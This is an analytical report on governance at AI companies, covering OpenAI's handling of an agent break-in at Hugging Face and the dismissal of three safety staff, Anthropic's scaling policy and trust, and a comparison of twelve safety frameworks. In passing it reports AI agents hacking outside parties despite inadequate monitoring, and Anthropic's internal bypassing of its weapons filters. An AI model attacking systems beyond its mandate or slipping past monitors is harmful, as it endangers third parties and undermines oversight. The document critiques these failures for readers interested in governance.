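Besides pausing some training and tightening its security rules, OpenAI planned to centralise its response to incidents. The Preparedness reorganisation, by contrast, reportedly spread risk assessment across several teams. The two choices can be compatible, since an emergency needs one person in command more than a risk assessment does. On September 12 the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Outsiders who tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents found gaps in it.

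OpenAI does not appear to have announced that anyone lost a job, a bonus or a promotion because of the break-in. The head of safety's departure does not look like a penalty either, because Chen reported it before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Thompson would not want OpenAI to pick a scapegoat, and an engineer who followed instructions would be a poor choice for punishment. But the reported exchange about monitoring involved executives with the power to slow the tests. The public does not know who they were or whether the SSC asked them about it.

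Outside pressure was mild at first. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation on the day it admitted its part in the attack. Later in July he asked it to publish the agents' records and to commit $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* pointed out that neither demand was a lawsuit. A more serious challenge came on November 16, when California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court can compel testimony and documents, so the case could reveal who made decisions about the test. But the defendant is the company, so a judgement could still leave nobody inside OpenAI personally answerable.

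### Three dismissals and a letter

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) summarised what was known a week later. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

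On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which in their view share responsibility for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, and to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. They also asked it to support open discussion with outside researchers and to set out clearly how employees may work with them.

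The three describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he received nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni recalled being told on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says that he never shared the company's intellectual property, that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and that he kept his managers informed.

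Wang's case was about an executive's email inbox, which she had access to for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. According to the letter, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also said the company strongly agreed with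 the three employees' recommendations.

Later in October, Constantin reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who had investigated the break-in.

A company can fairly object to disappearing messages, because it has to protect its secrets and may later need to show a court or a regulator what its staff told outsiders. Employees also cannot easily prove that messages were harmless once they are gone. But many people who care about security use that setting out of habit, and using it does not show that anyone revealed anything confidential. The three say they never revealed confidential information.

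The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were retaliation. Employers often keep the details of dismissals private, sometimes for the employee's benefit, and Wang's case in particular may have had little to do with outside researchers. It would be most useful to know what rules OpenAI had in August about talking to METR. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues say the company was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along. OpenAI also agreed with their recommendations, including one to make the rules clear, which is slightly at odds with its claim that they already were. It could publish the rules that applied at the time without revealing anything about the three people.

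### Staff as a source of challenge

Employees are often the first to see that something is wrong with a model. According to the October letter from Congress, the two at OpenAI who warned about monitoring took a specific complaint to executives months before the weakness they described mattered. The executives responded but didn't make a change. The main limit of relying on staff to challenge decisions is that somebody with authority over the deadline has to act on their objections.

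The dismissals may make such objections rarer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, though the three have an interest in that claim and nobody outside OpenAI can easily check it. However, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition in July for slower development of the most advanced AI, according to the letter, and none of the reports on the dismissals described any punishment for signing. Still, signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than being the only person who tells an executive that a test is unsafe. The belief that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR could keep employees quiet even if it is wrong.

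Outside investigations could suffer as well. METR depended on OpenAI's staff to explain the data, answer questions and find records it did not know to ask for. If the next contact gives only short, cautious answers, METR may learn much less, even with the same formal access.

The choice of addressees was sensible because the SSC is above the managers who dismissed the three. The replies reported by Forlini, NPR and ABC News came from the company and the unnamed research leader, not the committee. The SSC may have looked into the matter privately, but employees deciding whether to raise a concern would have no way of knowing.

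In their October letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising such concerns, and gave the company until November 13 to answer. State whistleblower laws already protect some disclosures, and a promise would help, but the chief executive would still decide whether a particular dismissal broke that promise. OpenAI could instead require the SSC to approve any dismissal of senior safety staff, a protection like the one the three lines model gives the head of internal audit.

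## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. One executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is responsible for its policy on catastrophic risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, chooses most of its board. On paper, these arrangements address two weaknesses at OpenAI, where only the chief executive has to approve a release and nearly the same people sit on both boards.

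The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on December 2. The policy covers only the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and has four thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by one could lead to a catastrophe, and one concerns models that automate research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, one of the dangers OpenAI tracks.

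### Who writes and approves a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. Staff specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then check it for weak reasoning and missing evidence. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

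Sending the comments to directors is a good rule because they can see what critics inside the company wrote without asking for it, but they see it after the decision. The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would give the RSO a veto that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks.

Anthropic might find that the AI industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, but argue that its own models add little to it. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report as well as the chief executive and the RSO. This is the trust's strongest power over a release, but it depends on somebody deciding that the argument played a major role, and the RSO makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy.

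Each report must estimate the risk that remains from each threat, assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This makes the chief executive and the RSO answerable for the overall risk, a form of accountability that Ziosi and colleagues found missing in much of the industry. But the policy sets no numerical limit, so a risk is acceptable if those two find the argument for it persuasive.

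Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment. The review may catch mistakes, but it seems odd to ask a model to check a report on whether models like it are dangerous, and the review should not be counted as independent.

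The reports do not coincide with releases, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only staff use, it has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, so staff could work with the model for weeks before anyone outside the company hears about the danger. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

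### An officer with several jobs

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves development and release decisions, ensures the policy has enough resources, and checks major contracts against it. The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports of violations. This is close to ISO's definition of a risk owner, since the RSO has authority and is accountable for the result. But Campos and colleagues would separate the person who challenges decisions from the people who make them, and the RSO does both.

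The policy does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. If Kaplan still has the job, the person who approves a release on safety grounds also helps lead the science behind the model.

He would have a large financial interest too. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is roughly 1.4% of the company, or about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected in October. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion. However, a co-founder knows the models well and can probably refuse Amodei more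 easily than a hired risk manager could.

Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic must investigate each report, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation. It must update the board every quarter on all reports, including those that turned out to be wrong. It must also tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it does not have to tell the public.

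In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also describes an informal way for employees to ask whether something might be a breach, which should help those who are unsure. It is less clear whether the protections would help an employee in the position of OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, whose dispute was about how he had dealt with outside investigators.

### What version 3.0 gave up and added

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, and not to train or release a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, dropped that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following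 them unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models, which could leave the world less safe. When Anthropic wrote the policy, it said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

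This resembles the excuse that Thompson rejected, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." But Anthropic also claims that the outcome would be worse without it, and Thompson's reply does not settle whether that is true. The answer depends on whether competitors copy Anthropic's safeguards or work faster because Anthropic is close behind them, and nobody has good evidence on how those two effects compare.

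Some commitments to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers a competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the case version 3.0 was written to deal with. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

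In exchange, version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but they have dates, so outsiders can check them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method for bypassing the company's biological and chemical weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on October 6. Anthropic made the comparison itself, so the record is stronger evidence that the team met its own test than that the filters are safe.

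### What the trust gained in April

Under version 3.2, from April 29, 2026, the trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need the trust's approval. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards. Before that, the trust had less control over what it learned. A board or trust that depends entirely on management's account of a model can do little with its other powers.

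Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like it. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and have 30 days to comment in public. They can criticise the company's reasoning and its redactions as long as they do not reveal confidential information. METR had less freedom when it visited OpenAI, which could remove anything that was not already public.

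Anthropic must arrange a review, public or private, whenever the trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, meaning that it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that using AI to do AI research roughly doubles the pace of progress.

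Version 3.4 clarified that second test in July. If progress would have slowed sharply without AI, and AI tools only kept it going at the old pace, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because a steady trend is likely to stay steady and the company wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The reasoning makes sense, but Anthropic could come to depend heavily on AI for its research before it had to accept outside review, unless the trust asked for a review sooner. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part is the research threshold, outside review of any heavily redacted report is now compulsory.

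In at least one outside review, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That conclusion is reassuring about the models in the report, but the doubts about method matter more for later models, because a weak method that correctly finds low risk in fairly safe models can also find low risk in models that are less safe.

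### Four seats out of seven

The trust's main power is to choose directors. In 2023 it could elect one of five, and that number was due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 it had the right to fill four of seven seats.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a writer who posts under the name loops (2026) worked out who held each board seat on October 7. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

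The vacancy matters because the chief executive breaks ties, unless he has a conflict of interest. If the three trust directors voted to stop a release and Razavi and the two Amodeis voted to go ahead, the vote would be tied and Dario Amodei would decide. If someone who agreed with the other trust directors held the fourth seat, he would lose four to three. The trust fills that seat, so it had gone more than four months without a majority it could have had.

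The trust has five seats, and one of those was empty too. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. In August he left to join the executives he had helped oversee, becoming the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Trustees who can hope for a job in management have a reason to stay on good terms with management.

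The remaining four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Stubbs. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes members with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four became known for work on AI safety. This is partly why the power to call in outside reviewers is useful. Existing trustees elect new ones for one-year terms.

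Loops pointed out that neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a separate voting agreement was public as of October. The governing agreement presumably lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, and outsiders cannot rule out that the voting agreement requires the trust to appoint certain kinds of director. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Loops found a milder power in the company's charter, under which the trust must receive advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and can then try to stop them through its directors.

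### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 in order to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the directors the trust does not choose |
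| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Before the listing, investors with preferred shares had their own director. Under the new terms, the founders and the trust can between them elect the whole board. The founders vote as a group, and if most of them cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg reports that the founders lose this share once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only about a third of them in any year.

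The founders' share limits how much investors can press the company to compromise on safety. It also prevents investors who think Anthropic is taking too much risk from voting anyone out. They do gain the right under US securities law to sue over misleading statements in the filing, which warns of catastrophic risks. A court would then be a forum with real power, though it would mainly be concerned with investors' losses.

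Narasimhan and Liddell now make up the board's committee on safety and risk, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. Both hold trust seats, so neither owes his place to the founders, which is better than having a committee of executives. But the committee has only two members, and one of them runs a large drug company. Nasdaq doesn't require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee, because the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee.

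The filing also limits what the trust can do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could not order Anthropic to withdraw a model, and would have to persuade their directors to act or replace them with people who would.

### Evaluations that finished three days late

In 2024 Anthropic's policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. One round of tests finished three days late because the teams were improving their methods for drawing out the models' abilities. Anthropic identified the delay when it reviewed its first year under the policy, and disclosed it on October 15, 2024, along with a new version of the policy that lengthened the interval to six months.

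The company's explanation, that a tight schedule had encouraged rushed tests, was reasonable. Three days probably made no difference to anyone's safety, and few companies would have disclosed the breach. But Anthropic broke the rule, decided that the breach was harmless and then relaxed the rule, with no outsider involved at any stage. Anthropic did not identify anyone as responsible in the disclosure.

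The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. This lapse was potentially more serious, because a model tested without these techniques can look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps.

Today, an employee who noticed a late test could report it, and the board would hear about it within a quarter. Anthropic has also promised that an outside firm will review, about once a year, whether the company followed its own procedures. The firm might well catch a missed deadline, but it would not judge whether the tests were any good, because the policy limits its work to procedure.

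### The critics and Anthropic's reply

The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, argues that Anthropic used this freedom in version 3.0 to abandon its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was under control. He also objects that the company has a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Smaller changes have also loosened the company's commitments. Until July, every employee with regular clearance could read the full Risk Reports. Now Anthropic need only show the unredacted version to 200 people, though the rest still receive one with few redactions.

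Amodei replied to Calvin in October. According to Mowshowitz, he defended both frameworks by saying the company needs flexibility. He called the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises standards by showing that others can meet them. He listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters against biological weapons and its support for California's law on frontier AI. He also accepted that the company had made mistakes, including telling Congress in a letter that a "misconfiguration" was to blame for incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers, a claim Anthropic later walked back.

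The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. It does not answer Calvin's point about commitments, because commitments matter most when the people in charge no longer want to make that sacrifice. Publishing every change with its reasons does help. Critics could object to version 3.0 in detail because Anthropic had explained what it was giving up.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the trust's early period, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The 2023 account on the Harvard forum confirmed that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would grow over time. The account defended this as a "failsafe" against trustees who went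 wrong and called the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

The listing seems to move this power rather than remove it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Employees might be better guardians than investors, since some joined because of the company's mission, but they will also own shares. Since the essay appeared, the trust has gained a right to most of the board seats and to outside reviews, so it is no longer fair to call it powerless. It still does not appear to have publicly opposed management on an important decision.

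The trust had no visible role in the latest test of Anthropic's caution. On November 30 Amodei announced a six-week delay to the company's newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and in this case Anthropic was willing. Amodei has said that he may extend the delay in January, and under the policy he and the RSO can also decide to end it.

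## Twelve companies compared: risk officers, committees and internal audit

OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they make decisions, so critics can criticize the process in detail. Most of their competitors have described much less. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compared twelve companies by scoring what each had promised in writing.

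All twelve companies had published a safety framework, as they promised to do at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, made the same promise but had not kept it. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise and had not published a framework. The study therefore covers the more forthcoming companies, and an average for all developers would be lower.

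### How a framework earns points

SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from the approach that Campos and colleagues adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

SaferAI gives a framework 0% if it doesn't cover a subject, 10% for a bare mention, and 25% for partial coverage with few details. A structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, a thorough one with minor gaps gets 75%, an excellent answer gets 90%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three groups. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

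Microsoft received 50% for internal audit, the highest score any company got on this criterion, for stating that its framework is "subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". SaferAI could not tell from this whether the auditors would examine the AI risks and safeguards or only check that staff had followed procedure. A clear promise to examine the safeguards would presumably have scored higher.

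SaferAI gave G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, only 25% for promising "independent internal audits to verify compliance with our policy", because a company can comply with a policy whose safeguards do not work. SaferAI is right about that, but it is a little odd that G42 got 25% for stating a narrow scope for its audits while Microsoft got 50% for leaving the scope open.

### Four roles that are mostly missing

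The median governance score was 20%. Scores ranged from 7% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 49% for Anthropic. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 75% if it copied the best version of each governance practice found among the twelve.

The gap between the median and what companies' competitors have already put in writing is therefore 55 percentage points, the widest in any of the four groups. SaferAI suggests that this is because governance can borrow from older industries, while the methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, low governance scores are harder to excuse than low scores in the other groups, because a company can appoint an auditor without a scientific breakthrough.

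The gaps are clearest in four roles. Companies that do not appear in a row of this table scored 0%.

| Role | Highest score | Other companies with some credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A central team that coordinates the management of all AI risks | NVIDIA, 50% | Naver 25%, Magic 10% |
| A committee of managers dedicated to risk | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% |
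| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10% |

No company gets credit in all four rows, and a different one leads each row. Some of the credit is generous. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, got 50% for mentioning "teams tasked with risk management" without specifying their roles. Cohere got 25% because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to its chief scientist, who may also be responsible for building the models. Even for Anthropic, SaferAI could not tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them.

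Companies did much better on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They seem more willing to write down the conditions for a release than to appoint someone who can dispute whether a model has met them. The company in the invented release also had a clear rule but nobody to question the test.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores rate companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. SaferAI cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an example. xAI had promised to share test results for its models but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. Grok 4's hacking ability also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August.

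The study does not measure the quality of an arrangement either. OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight because its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them. The score does not reflect the overlap between OpenAI's two boards, which makes a reversal less likely.

Scoring also involves judgement, as SaferAI acknowledges. It gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on written commitments, where Google DeepMind relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". There are also small inconsistencies, such as SaferAI giving Amazon 10% for a risk committee in one passage and 0% in another.

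G42's scores need more caution because SaferAI, as it discloses, helped write G42's framework. Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos, who led the work on the arrangement behind the criteria, are also among the study's authors. G42 came third overall and second on governance, ahead of OpenAI. A framework written with help from the people who set the test will tend to match the test even if they mark it fairly, so a score from someone else would be more convincing.

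The study is also becoming outdated. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also published newer frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader comparison published in July, again ranked Anthropic first. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The index also covers technical research and other matters outside the frameworks, so the two rankings can differ without either being wrong.

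### Google DeepMind: an unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in April 2026, has a separate step for accepting risk, which many frameworks lack. If a model crosses a threshold for dangerous abilities, staff add safeguards and assess the residual risk. For the more serious thresholds, they also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Google then releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk.

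Google does not identify that function in the framework. The governance section is one paragraph, in which Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but does not say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI called this section thin but welcomed other parts of the new version.

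Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months earlier, gives a better answer. The Launch Review forum, inside Google DeepMind, approves model releases. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. The Launch Review forum is probably all or part of the governance function in the framework, but Google does not say so. It also does not say who sits on the forum or who can overrule it. Google describes the council as advisory, so the council's existence does not show that any Alphabet director reviews a particular release.

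The framework covers some use of models inside Google. If a model might be able to evade human control or speed up AI research, the governance function must accept the residual risk both before release and before staff put the model to high-risk uses internally. If a model could help someone make a weapon, the function is required to accept the residual risk only before outsiders get access. Google considers its background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

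When Google judges whether a risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether competitors have released similar models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have rules that depend on competitors too, but it is much harder to tell who would make that judgement at Google.

### Microsoft, Meta and G42

Microsoft scored highest on risk ownership, at 75%, because it delegates authority for managing risk to designated senior executives. These executives come close to ISO's definition of a risk owner. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, although SaferAI found that the company had not clearly defined the job. Microsoft scored 10% or less on its procedures for escalating problems, so it is less clear how a warning would reach the executives in an emergency.

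The February 2026 revision of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies only to highly capable models, and the company's general AI governance programme covers the rest. This reserves the strictest process for the models that need it, but if staff initially misjudge a highly capable model as less capable, the executives responsible for severe risks may never see it.

At Meta, a leadership team decides whether to go ahead with a model. SaferAI gave the company 75% for its rules for making that decision, but only 15% for governance overall. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only when the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that adds to a danger other tools already pose might not be covered. Meta consults outside experts "where relevant", and SaferAI found no clear role in Meta's framework for anyone to challenge the leadership team.

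G42 has the most precisely described committee of the five. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. The committee and the company's executive leadership receive detailed results of tests for dangerous abilities at least every six months. The members' titles suggest that none of them builds or sells models, which should make it easier for them to object. But it is unclear whether the committee makes decisions or only advises the executives, who would then have the final say. SaferAI gave it credit both as a committee that manages risk and as a group that "plausibly" challenges management. Those are different jobs, and if the committee makes the decisions, G42 needs someone else to challenge them.

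### xAI has not named its risk owners

xAI did something unusual in August 2025. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company promised to foster accountability by "designating risk owners" and making them responsible for reducing the risks it had identified. It did not identify any of them, even by job title.

The December 30 version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) also required risk owners to watch for serious incidents and carry out periodic audits to make sure that staff followed the framework. Auditing was a poor job to give them, because they would have been checking their own work. The framework still did not give the risk owners' names or posts.

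The current version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30, 2026. It moves the promise to designate risk owners to the section on reporting incidents and drops the audits. Legal and compliance reviews now check whether risk managers follow the framework. This separates checking from risk ownership, although a compliance review can be much narrower than an audit. xAI also doesn't specify who decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, only that it will go ahead if they are.

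After three versions in less than a year, the public still does not know who owns any risk at xAI. The company may have appointed the owners privately, and there are decent reasons not to publish the names of employees who work on weapons risks, but their job titles would be enough. Anthropic's policy sets out what its Responsible Scaling Officer must do without naming the person.

xAI has removed some of its numbers too. In both 2025 versions, it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. The second limit was very lenient, but outsiders could at least see it and complain. The June 2026 text refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving any figures.

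The 2025 versions also promised to protect employees who anonymously reported breaches of the framework. The current version lists "employee escalation" as a way to discover incidents but does not repeat that promise. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank sued, claiming that he lost his job for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Employees' willingness to speak up matters even more if risk owners are not publicly named.

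### What an internal auditor would do

Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% for internal audit, the third line in the three lines model. Francesca Gomez and colleagues set out what internal audit would involve in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, also from December 2025. They compared designs without testing them in a company, so their estimates of cost and disruption are informed judgements.

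A chief audit executive would run internal audit and report directly to the board. The executive would first study the company and rank its risks, then list everything the auditors could examine and propose a plan for the coming months for the board to approve. Auditors would carry out each review and report what they found. Because the plan is based on the risk ranking, they would review high-risk parts of the company often and might rarely review low-risk ones.

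OpenAI's tests of hacking ability in July 2026 would have been a good candidate for such a plan. An auditor could have compared the company's rules on monitoring with records of what it monitored, and interviewed staff. The two employees who reportedly warned executives that monitoring was inadequate would have had someone else to tell. The auditor could then have taken the problem to the board, whatever the executives thought about the deadline. This might not have prevented the break-in, since a board can also ignore a warning, but the directors would have had to decide what to do.

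Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which auditors could work:

- **The model.** Auditors check whether tests for dangerous abilities measure what they should, and whether filters hold up against attack. This is the most direct evidence about danger, but it goes out of date quickly as people find new ways round the filters. It is expensive and can delay a release.
- **The systems around the model.** Auditors check who can get access to an unreleased model, what the company records and monitors, and how it responds to incidents. These systems change more slowly than models.
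- **Governance.** Auditors check who may approve a release, who can override an objection and whether warnings reach the right people. This is the cheapest kind of audit and its results last longest.

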